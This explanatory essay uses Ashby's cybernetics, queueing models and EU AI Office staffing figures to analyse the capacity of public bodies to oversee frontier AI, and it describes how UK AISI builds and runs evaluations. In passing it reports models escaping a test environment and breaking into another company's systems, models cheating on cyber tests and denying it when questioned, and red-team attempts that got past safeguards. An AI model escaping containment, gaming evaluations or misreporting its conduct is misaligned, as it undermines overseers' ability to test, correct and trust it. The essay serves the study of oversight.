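# How public bodies can build the capacity to oversee frontier AI

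## Why overseers fall behind, and what regulator variety means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and several governments have set up public bodies to find out what the models can do, notice when something goes wrong and get the companies to fix it. These bodies start at a disadvantage. The companies employ more engineers, can look inside their own systems and can change a model whenever they like. An overseer has to ask for access, and once it finds a problem, it may have only two or three ways to respond.

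Overseers differ mainly in what the law lets them do. An evaluation institute is a public body that mainly tests advanced AI models, usually without the power to approve or ban them. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. Britain's evaluation institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American one is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and was later called CAISI until autumn 2026.

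A regulator with legal powers can demand information, order changes or fine a company. One example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Private or third-party auditors, which are separate from the developer, check its models or safety practices.

Headcounts give a rough idea of how far behind these bodies are, but not of whether ten more testers would do more good than one new legal power. That comparison is easier with a single scale for what an overseer can see and what it can do. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines, animals and organisations, provides such a scale.

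### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated regulation as a game between two players with a table in front of them. The first player, the disturbance, picks a row. The second player, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and the regulator wins if it is the letter he wanted. His simplest table looks like this:

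| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get outcome *a* by answering the first disturbance with β, the second with α, and the third with γ. Each disturbance requires a different response, so a regulator missing any one of the three could not get *a* every time.

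Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states a system can be in, or the number of distinct responses a regulator can make. For an AI overseer, disturbances are the ways an AI system can fail, responses are the measures the overseer can take, and outcomes are what then happens to the public.

The general result rests on one condition: under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. (In the table, no column contains the same letter twice.) Suppose there are 64 kinds of failure and the overseer has 8 responses. It has to settle on some response for each failure, so at least one response must serve for 8 failures or more. By the condition, that response leads each of those failures to a different outcome. So at least 8 different outcomes remain, however cleverly the overseer assigns its responses. In general:

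number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

People often count variety in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, and then the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

With 64 failures and 8 responses, that is 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or 8 outcomes again. The law of requisite variety sets this minimum, but an actual regulator may do worse. One of Ashby's tables has nine disturbances and three responses, for which the formula gives three outcomes, but a row-by-row check shows that even the best choice of responses leaves five.

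Eight remaining outcomes would be no problem if all eight were harmless, which is why Ashby wanted someone to decide which outcomes are acceptable before any discussion of regulation. If only one is acceptable, it appears at most once in each column under the condition, so 8 responses can bring at most 8 of the 64 failures to it. At least 56 failures then lead to unacceptable outcomes. If four outcomes are acceptable, the overseer can handle up to 32 failures.

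All this assumes the 64 failures are equally likely. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, instead write the law with Shannon entropy, which weights each state by its probability. If one kind of failure made up half of all cases and the other 63 shared the rest evenly, variety would fall from 6 bits to about 4. That makes the overseer's job look much easier, and probably too easy, because entropy doesn't account for harm. A rare failure that kills people adds no more to the total than an equally rare spelling mistake.

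### Powers without information

So far the overseer has known exactly which failure it faced. Suppose instead that it knows only whether a model passed or failed a test. It can then use at most two responses, one for each result. Against 64 possible failures, two responses leave at least 32 outcomes (6 − 1 = 5 bits), however many powers the overseer holds.

Ashby's version of this limit is that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In theory, the remedy takes only three independent yes-or-no findings, which sort the failures into eight groups and so let the regulator use all eight responses. A fourth finding does not lower the floor any further, because the number of responses is then the limit.

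One exercise in his book combines both shortages. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence arrives through ten signallers, each of whom sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's variety of 10 million. He sends out orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Better intelligence would help him up to a point, but eventually he could not issue orders fast enough to use it.

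### Detect, judge, act

Regulator variety is the range of situations an oversight body can tell apart and respond to differently. The body has to detect a failure, judge what kind it is and what response it calls for, and act. The step that allows the fewest distinctions limits the body's variety. An institute that can identify fifty separate weaknesses in a model but can only publish or keep quiet has two responses. A regulator with a long statute may not be much better off if its only information is a two-page summary from the company.

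Ashby made the same distinction between sensing and acting. His examples are a driver who cannot see through a wet windscreen and a ship whose rudder is stuck. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which aims to define control before addressing its loss, describes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing can be too coarse or too late, decision-makers can freeze or stick to a rule that no longer fits, and an intervention can come at the wrong time. The paper also requires that whoever is in control can set and reset goals, which the table takes for granted.

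The table understates the problem of lateness because its regulator always moves before the outcome appears. A thermostat, by contrast, starts heating only after the temperature has dropped. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior to regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. Error-controlled regulation always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas a regulator with direct information about causes could in principle remove all of it. An overseer that learns about failures from incident reports is, like the thermostat, reacting after the fact. Testing before release at least gives it a chance to respond to the cause.

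The same article contains a theorem about the middle step, judging. People tend to know it by its title, that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Conant and Ashby proved something narrower. They assume that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities, that the regulator's response can depend on the state, and that success means minimizing the entropy of the outcomes, which makes them as predictable as possible.

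The proof starts with a regulator that has already reached that minimum. If it sometimes gave one response and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes, then shifting some probability towards the likelier outcome would make the outcomes more predictable. That is impossible, because they are already as predictable as possible. So in any given state, every response the regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns a single response to each state of the system, which they call a model.

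Even a lookup table counts as a model in this sense, and so does a rule that gives the same response to every state, if no more varied rule would do better. The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby grant that more complicated ones can do equally well without being models. Success here means only that the outcome is predictable, so a regulator that always produced the same disaster would count as perfectly successful.

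So the theorem supports the modest claim that an overseer should decide in advance how it will respond to what it might find, and keep revising those decisions. It does not prove that the overseer needs a deep theory of neural networks, though it is sometimes used that way. Conant and Ashby allow the system's probabilities to change over time, provided the regulator's rule changes with them. Responses that officials drew up for chatbots are unlikely to suit agents that run code and spend money.

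### Amplifiers and attenuators

If the variety on the two sides does not match, one can raise the lower or reduce the higher. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, built a theory of organisations on this idea. An amplifier, such as software that runs thousands of tests overnight or a legal right to question engineers, increases what the overseer can detect or do. An attenuator, such as a reporting threshold, a standard form or a random sample, reduces what the overseer has to judge.

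Every overseer needs attenuators. Someone who reads two hundred transcripts out of a million is using one. But an attenuator discards information, and its designer had to guess which information would not matter. A threshold that exempts small models, for example, will also exempt a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

The effect of a reduction also depends on what is reduced. A rule that keeps AI systems away from the controls of power stations prevents certain failures, so it lowers V(disturbances). A report form with eight boxes only reduces the number of distinctions the overseer can see. The 64 kinds of failure still occur, and the minimum variety of outcomes is unchanged. When an agency says that it has made its caseload manageable, it is worth asking whether it has reduced the kinds of failure that occur or only the categories it records.

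Beer's partial remedy for signals that get lost on the way up was the algedonic channel, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes it as an alarm that skips the management hierarchy and goes unfiltered to whoever is accountable. For an AI overseer, that could be a direct line to the head of the agency for a frightened tester or an engineer inside a company.

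### How far does the analogy hold?

Nobody can count the states of an AI industry. The 64 failures above are invented, and another analyst could divide the same events into 20 or 2,000. Ashby acknowledged that his law does not rest on experiment. It is a theorem about arranging letters in a rectangle, so no finding about AI could refute it, and the law by itself cannot establish that any particular agency is too small. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, criticizes people who apply it to institutions and whole nations, and calls such applications "more art than science".

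That seems fair as a warning against fake precision, since a claim that an agency is short by 4.2 bits would not be credible. But one can often tell which of the three steps is narrowest without counting anything. For example, an institute with excellent tests but no right to see a model before release is limited by its lack of access.

The condition about columns is a bigger worry, because real responses break it all the time. Suspension is the obvious case. Switch a model off and it no longer matters which of 64 ways it was failing: they all lead to the same outcome, and one response has dealt with everything. Ashby covered such cases. If the same outcome can turn up as many as k times in a column, the floor drops by log k:

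V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

With 64 failures, 8 responses and k = 8, that is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 bits, so a single outcome is now possible. Another of his tables has five disturbances and four responses. One response gives the desired result against four of the five disturbances, so a regulator with that response and one other could always get the desired result.

So an overseer can make up for not understanding a model by using a blunt measure such as suspension, and sometimes it should. But suspension also takes the model away from everyone who was using it for something harmless. Ashby allowed a target to have several parts, each of which the outcome must satisfy. If the public wants both safety and the system's benefits, suspension meets only the first part of the target. Officials will also hesitate to suspend a model over anything short of an emergency, and the companies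 know this. A body with only that power therefore lacks a way to deal with ordinary, moderate failures.

Extra variety also has to be of the right kind. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) gives the example of a robot that must fit four types of screw. The robot has to tell four situations apart and act on each, and if the factory adds two more types, it has to manage six. Teaching it to weld would increase its overall variety but would not help it fit the screws. Similarly, if an agency cannot tell whether a model helps people make pathogens, hiring twenty lawyers will not give it that ability.

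Finally, unlike Ashby's disturbances, companies can learn what a regulator plans to test and prepare a model for the evaluations they expect. The rows of the table therefore shift in response to the columns. Ashby noted the connection to game theory, where attack and parry alternate as they do between predator and prey, but did not develop it. A response that works this year may work less well next year, so a simple count of responses will overstate the overseer's capacity.

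### Can people keep up at all?

The stronger objection is that Ashby's law makes oversight hopeless. People read, think and decide at a more or less fixed speed, while AI systems get faster and more numerous every year. If human regulators have a fixed capacity and what they must regulate keeps growing, the share they can control shrinks towards nothing, however the agency is reorganised. Ashby was nearly as pessimistic. He reckoned that even a dictator's regulation of a country amounts to only one man-power, though he added that the future would have to test this.

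Telukunta and colleagues apply the argument to companies that run fleets of AI agents. They claim that unaided human oversight "fails structurally" because the agents act at a volume that no human team can inspect. Their three empirical studies categorize documented failures, commercial tools and public deployments. None of the studies measures how much a human team can inspect, so the claim rests on Ashby's law and the volume of agent activity.

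The word "unaided" matters because, under their own condition for adequate oversight, human variety multiplied by the gain from amplification must at least equal the variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak. A team that can handle 8 kinds of case and faces 64 needs a gain of 8. Whether tools, including AI tools, can supply that gain is an empirical question that the law of requisite variety does not settle.

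A second reply is that the overseer may have overcounted the disturbances. Ashby pointed out that first estimates are often too high because they treat things that occur together as independent. Suppose the 64 failures come from six yes-or-no properties of a model, and research shows that three of the six always occur together. Then there are four independent properties and 16 kinds of failure. With 8 responses, the minimum number of outcomes drops from eight to two without the agency hiring anyone. Ashby called this kind of connection a constraint, and thought it was the only hope for a regulator who could neither increase his capacity nor accept a worse result. This is a good argument for spending part of an oversight budget on research into why models fail.

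When disturbances repeat, people can design a regulator once and leave it to run, instead of making each decision one at a time. The speed of human thought then limits the design work but not the daily operation. Ashby's example is a water bath that suffers one of three disturbances every minute. Over 400 minutes there are 3 to the power of 400 possible sequences, too many for anyone to plan for one by one, but a device with three rules can handle them all. A public body can do something similar by writing standing rules or by requiring a company to install controls that act within seconds.

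These replies are probably good enough to defeat the claim that the law by itself makes human oversight impossible, but they do not show that any existing body keeps up. A constraint that researchers found in one generation of models may not hold in the next. Somebody also has to check the checking tools, which takes up some of the human time the tools were meant to save. Standing rules work for failures that recur, but many people who worry about frontier AI are most concerned about something that has never happened before.

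An overseer that still has too little capacity after all this can only choose which problems to give up controlling. Ashby's ecologist, who has more infections than he can control, may target the viral ones and leave the bacterial ones alone. An AI agency in the same position might put nearly all its testers on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leave a chatbot's bad financial advice to the ordinary courts.

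## Estimating how much capacity is missing

Before an agency gives up tasks or asks for more money, it should work out how much capacity it lacks. Working hours are a more practical unit than bits. An agency with too few hours finishes its work late or skips some of it.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. List everything the agency must judge in a year: new models, major updates, companies' safety documents, incident reports and complaints.
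2. Estimate how much specialist time each kind of item needs, and from which specialists.
3. Set a date by which an answer is useful. For a test of a new model that is probably the release date. For a report of a cyberattack in progress it may be the same afternoon.
4. Compare the total with the time of the staff who can do this work, after subtracting leave, training and their other duties.

The third step is easy to leave out. Without it, the estimate is just the year's work divided by the hours one person can supply, which is too low, often by a lot.

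### An illustrative team of eight

The numbers in this example are invented. Eight testers work together as one team for 40 weeks a year. Companies release 20 models a year, and each needs 12 person-weeks of testing, which takes the team 1.5 weeks. Testing all 20 models takes 30 weeks, so the team is busy 75% of the time and has ten weeks to spare.

It will still deliver many of its results late, because releases do not arrive at even intervals. Three may come in a fortnight and then none for a month, and the team cannot use the empty month to test models that don't exist yet. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. In its simplest model, items arrive at random, a single server (here the whole team) takes them in order, and the time each one needs varies randomly around an average. If ρ is the share of the time that the server is busy, then:

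average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average service time

With ρ at 0.75, the average wait before testing starts is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 weeks, and the result comes six weeks after the model arrives. If the number of releases rises by a fifth, to 24, the team is busy for 36 of its 40 weeks, or 90% of the time, and the average wait triples to 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 weeks.

This happens because the formula divides by 1 − ρ, the share of the team's time that is spare. A backlog shrinks only when the team finishes models faster than new ones arrive. With 25% spare time, the team can clear a backlog fairly soon, but with 10% the next cluster of releases usually arrives first. If the agency hires for exactly the average demand, the team has no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

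A staffing estimate based only on total workload ignores all this. Multiplying 24 releases by 12 person-weeks and dividing by 40 weeks per tester gives 7.2 testers, so eight would seem more than enough. Suppose an answer is useful only if it comes within four working weeks of the AI model's arrival. In the same queueing model, the share of answers that meet a deadline *t* is 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the average total time, including testing.

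| Releases a year | Testers | Time busy | Average wait | Answers within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 75% | 4.5 weeks | 49% |
| 24 | 8 | 90% | 13.5 weeks | 23% |
| 24 | 9 | 80% | 5.3 weeks | 45% |
| 24 | 10 | 72% | 3.1 weeks | 61% |
| 24 | 14 | 51% | 0.9 weeks | 90% |

Adding a ninth tester cuts the average wait by about eight weeks. But to deliver nine in ten answers on time, the agency needs 14 testers, nearly twice the number given by simple division, and they would have no release to test for almost half the year. A finance ministry will probably object. The best reply is that testers can build tools and do research in the quiet weeks, provided they can drop that work when a model arrives.

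### What the formula leaves out

Some of the omissions make the wait look longer than it would be. If every release needed exactly 1.5 weeks, the waits would halve, to 2.25 weeks for 20 releases and 6.75 for 24. Companies can warn an agency before a launch, so releases need not arrive at random. The formula also gives a long-run average, so a team that was busy 90% of the time but began with no backlog would need several years of steady demand before its average wait reached 13.5 weeks.

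Other omissions have the opposite effect and make the estimated waits too short. Companies that time their launches in response to one another will bunch them more than chance would. The waits are also in working weeks, and there are 40 of those in a year, so a wait of 4.5 working weeks lasts nearly six calendar weeks.

The eight testers are not interchangeable either. Suppose two are biologists and each release needs 3.5 person-weeks of their time. Twenty releases would take 70 of their 80 available person-weeks, so they would be 88% busy while the team as a whole is 75% busy. Hiring another cybersecurity tester would not shorten the wait for the biologists.

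Perhaps the largest omission is that real agencies usually cut tests short rather than let a queue grow to 13 weeks. The reports still come out on release day, but they contain less, and nobody outside the agency sees a backlog. To know its shortfall, an agency should therefore record which planned tests its staff dropped, as well as how long each model waited.

### How many people work at the EU AI Office?

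The EU AI Office is a good place to try the method because journalists and officials have published about a dozen counts of its staff, which at first seem to differ widely.

The largest staffing figures cover the whole AI Office. When the European Commission set it up, Kroet (2024) reported a plan for 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. The Commission later put the staff at more than 125. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

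These people work in six units, some of which promote AI instead of policing it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) mentions units called "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI for Societal Good". Two units enforce the rules relevant here. Unit A2 handles regulation and compliance, and unit A3, the safety unit, oversees the most advanced models.

The smaller numbers are all counts of A3 or of people who do its work. Around the start of enforcement, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cited the researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate of about 35. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gave 37. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relayed a New York Times figure of about 40. These are most likely counts of the same group on different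 dates, or with different rules about whom to include. What follows would change little whether the true number is 35 or 42.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that A2 and A3 together had 71 people, so A2 must have had roughly 30 to 35. It also reported that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027. AP wrote of "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring companies. These are probably the same posts, although AP's wording suggests that the people were about to start work. If so, the two units would have about 110 people by the end of 2027, provided that the Commission fills the posts and nobody leaves. Its pay scales and slow procedures make the posts difficult to fill.

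Virkkunen replied that the majority of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That majority could be as few as just over 20 people, and some of them will be managing others or reading documents rather than testing models. The headline figure of 140 therefore probably overstates testing capacity by a factor of seven or more.

### What the office has to do with them

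Gardhouse and colleagues describe what the office receives. A company must notify it when the company expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Companies that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's rules, also send a safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must submit a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they act in good faith. The office also receives alerts from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, and reports of serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds three channels for complaints: one for the public, one for whistleblowers, and one for businesses that build on other companies'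 models.

If a model report arrives on launch day and then waits 4.5 weeks, the public has been using the model for more than a month before anyone in Brussels reads about its risks. If the report also arrives three weeks after launch, as permitted, the gap is closer to two months.

The office also creates work for itself. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If each reply took an official one week to check (an invented figure), checking that set would take three-quarters of one person's 40-week year. Replies to a shared deadline also arrive together, which creates a longer backlog than if they were spread out.

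The calculation also requires the number of items of each kind that arrive and the time each takes. Gardhouse and colleagues give neither, and the result depends heavily on the time per item. Suppose A3 has 24 technical staff who spend half their time assessing new models, or 480 person-weeks a year, and there are 20 releases a year. If an assessment takes 12 person-weeks, the work fills half the available time and the unit can answer fairly promptly. If it takes 24, the unit has no slack and the queue keeps growing. Whether the same staff are enough therefore depends on how thorough an assessment the Commission wants.

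The office's cases also vary more in length than the testers' did. Much of its work is reading documents, but it occasionally runs a long investigation, for which it can appoint outside experts. Suppose the eight-person team again has 20 cases a year, but 16 are document reviews that take 3 person-weeks each and 4 are investigations that take 48. The average case still takes 12 person-weeks, and the team is still busy 75% of the time. But the average wait rises from 4.5 weeks to 7.3, because a review that needs two days of the team's time can get stuck behind an investigation that needs six weeks. Separate teams for reviews and investigations would prevent this, but each would be small, and neither could help when the other was overloaded.

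### What the staffing targets rest on

Several people have proposed a number of staff. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wanted over 200 in A2 and A3 by the end of 2025. He took his figure from the Commission's promise of 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and asked for "the same ambition". This may be a fair argument about priorities, but supervising frontier models is a different job from supervising platforms, and the argument gives no reason to think both need the same number of people.

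He also concluded that Britain had five times the AI Office's capacity, by comparing the over 150 staff then at Britain's AISI with the roughly 30 people in Brussels who were working on the AI Act. This compares all of AISI's staff with only part of the AI Office's. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* allows a better comparison for 2025. AISI had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, while the AI Office had more than 125 and had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring. Britain therefore had about twice as many staff and perhaps three times as many technical staff. Even these ratios understate the difference in how many people were free to test models, because the AI Office had well over 100 responsibilities and AISI had no law to enforce.

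The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports Pour Demain's finding that projected staff and budgets look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but doesn't explain how the think tank arrived at 160. Eight think tanks later asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item. Such a letter would show political support for the number but wouldn't be evidence that 160 is right. Transformer's article also mentions "160 total staff", but that is a different figure, made up of the 125 people already in post and 35 whom the Commission planned to hire, across all six units.

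Gardhouse and colleagues report that the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice asked for 100 full-time staff in the safety unit and 200 for the whole of the Act's implementation. Their view probably deserves more weight than the others because they designed the documents that staff now have to read. Still, their figures are informed judgements rather than estimates based on a count of the workload.

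| Proposal | Whom it covers | In post, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 by the end of 2025 (Voss) | Units A2 and A3 | 71 |
| At least 160 by 2030 (Pour Demain) | Supervision of general-purpose models | 35 to just over 40 in A3, plus some of A2 |
| 100 (drafters of the Code) | Unit A3 | 35 to just over 40 |
| 200 (drafters of the Code) | Everyone implementing the Act | At least 71 |

Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the AI Office with METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They argue that if one organisation needs that many people for one class of risk, the AI Office can hardly cover every class with its current staff.

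This is useful as a sanity check. Multiplying 30 by the four main dangers that A3 watches for (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation) would add little, even though the result, 120, is close to what the reformers want. METR chose its own size and programme, and its staff don't have to process filings or investigate companies. The four dangers also share tools and test environments, and agents are involved in at least two of them, so a regulator would not need four separate teams of METR's size. However, a regulator could need more staff than METR for the same testing, because METR can decline to test a model when it is busy, while a regulator that did so would leave a company unsupervised.

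None of these targets is based on a published count of work items and hours, so the difference between 160 and 200 is not meaningful. The office is probably still short of people, because the proposals differ in their reasoning but all recommend at least doubling the current staff, and the Commission itself is adding about 40. The targets don't show which specialists those 40 should be.

### Next year's workload

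A target for 2030 also depends on how many models companies will release that year. In the illustrative example, if releases grew by 20% a year, the eight testers' workload would rise from 20 models a year to 24 and then to about 29, but they can test at most 26 or 27. Within two years, a team that had seemed large enough would have more models than it could test, and a government needs almost that long to create posts and fill them.

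After four years there would be 41 releases. If each also needed 10% more testing every year, because the models can do more, the work would occupy 18 testers, up from 6 at the start, before any allowance for queues. But growth might be slower, or better tools might cut the hours each model needs. Anyone who sets a fixed number for 2030 is guessing about all of this, usually without saying so.

The office's duties also changed in 2026, when amendments made it responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph expected these duties to worsen its staffing problem.

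Some of the office's work is unrelated to model releases. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarizes, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act. Such an incident can occupy the best technical staff for weeks, and an estimate that counted only releases would have set aside no time for it. The office could call on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, but they are advisers, and the office would need to know in advance how many could drop their other work at short notice.

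For these reasons, a hiring rule may be more useful than a hiring target. For example, an agency could ask for more testers when its current ones have been busy more than 75% of the time for two consecutive quarters, or when fewer than 90% of answers arrive in time to be useful. For this, it would need to log its hours and dropped tests, and the log would also provide the figures missing from the current argument about 160 or 200.

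## Building a public team that tests models

The eight testers in the example above spent 12 person-weeks on each model, but that doesn't include building the tests, which can take far longer than running them. Britain's AISI took five months to design, build and secure its hardest cybersecurity test, Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it.

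AISI is the main example here because it has tested models since 2023 and publishes a fair amount about how it does so. It says it has over 100 technical staff.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a risk and a decision that the result could change, because a test that would lead nobody to act differently adds nothing to regulator variety. In its first year, AISI chose to focus on cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Different people can act on the results in each area. If a model can break into company networks unaided, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, can change its advice. If people can get round a model's safeguards, the developer has to fix them.

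Next, the team builds tasks. AISI's cyber testers began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find hidden data. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders use. The testers therefore moved on to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to a full takeover.

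A score also needs a baseline. AISI rates its shorter cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that testers timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Results from an earlier model take less work to collect, and they help show whether a test is simply easy. Two new models solved Zero Energy, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed it every time, which suggests that the test was not simply easy.

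Before the run, the team fixes how much computing each attempt may use and how many attempts there will be. The usual unit of computing is the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. On The Last Ones, it allowed up to 100 million tokens because it wanted to know how far a model could get. The number of attempts can vary if the team sets the rule for stopping in advance. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing only where an estimate is still too uncertain.

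During the run, the model works in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the team's other systems. The team then reads the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. These can show that the model failed because a tool was broken, or that it succeeded by a shortcut, which a score alone cannot. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests did cheat, and most did not admit it when questioned, so testers cannot rely on asking the model instead of reading what it did. Long runs produce more text than a small team can read closely, and AISI combines automated scanning, which makes errors of its own, with reading by experts.

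Finally, the team reports its findings to the developer and publishes what it can. If the developer sees the findings first, it can point out mistakes in the test set-up and fix weaknesses before outsiders learn about them. It can also argue for gentler wording, which is a reason to settle beforehand who controls the final text.

### What three completions in ten attempts can show

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's later post gives 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 without explaining the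 change, and reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times.

| Model | Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 (first report) | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (later post) | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 | 26% to 88% |

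The intervals, which are not AISI's, assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen that rarely.

Three completions prove that the model can carry out this attack, though one would have been enough. They don't show whether it usually succeeds or usually fails, since the interval includes both. They also don't show that the newer checkpoint is better, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The average number of steps completed uses more of the information in each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, although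 the steps may not be equally hard.

With 40 attempts and 12 completions, the interval would shrink to about 17% to 47%, but it would still describe only one network. If The Last Ones has an unusual weakness that suits the model, more runs won't correct for it. To learn how the model does on company networks in general, AISI needs to test it on more of them.

For some decisions the wide interval hardly matters. If the true success rate is 7% and an attacker can try ten times unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is about 50%, which is surely enough to justify a warning. But on a real network, somebody may well notice the failed attempts. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had given it access.

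### Inspect, and what other bodies can reuse

Much of the software used to run an evaluation is the same whether the subject is biology or hacking. In April 2024, AISI made its framework, Inspect, open source, so anyone can use and modify it for free.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, often with the correct answers. The solver controls how the model attempts them, whether by answering a single question or by working through a long session with tools. The scorer marks the result, either by applying a fixed rule or by using another model to grade it. To test a new model, the team can keep all three parts and change only the model.

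AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests (Inspect Evals), a toolkit for sandboxes, and Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse transcripts. In June 2026 it also released parts of the research software behind its evaluations. A new institute with six engineers can therefore start with these tools instead of taking its first months to write its own. Two institutes that run the same test with the same settings can also compare their results, which is difficult if each has written its own test.

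Public bodies save much less by reusing test tasks than by reusing software. Developers may train on published questions and answers, even by accident, so the most sensitive tests have to stay private, and each body must build some of its own or borrow them in confidence. A team that uses free software also still needs biologists. And if every institute relies on the same scorer, a mistake in it will affect all their results, and their agreement will wrongly look like independent confirmation.

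### Testing safeguards

The cyber results above measure ability with the developer's protections switched off. In a safeguard test, the protections stay on and testers try to get the model to give help it should refuse. The public risk depends on both ability and safeguards, so a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that helps anybody.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had tested 22 models, whose names it withheld, in 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and perform illicit tasks. AISI identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, and every model was vulnerable.

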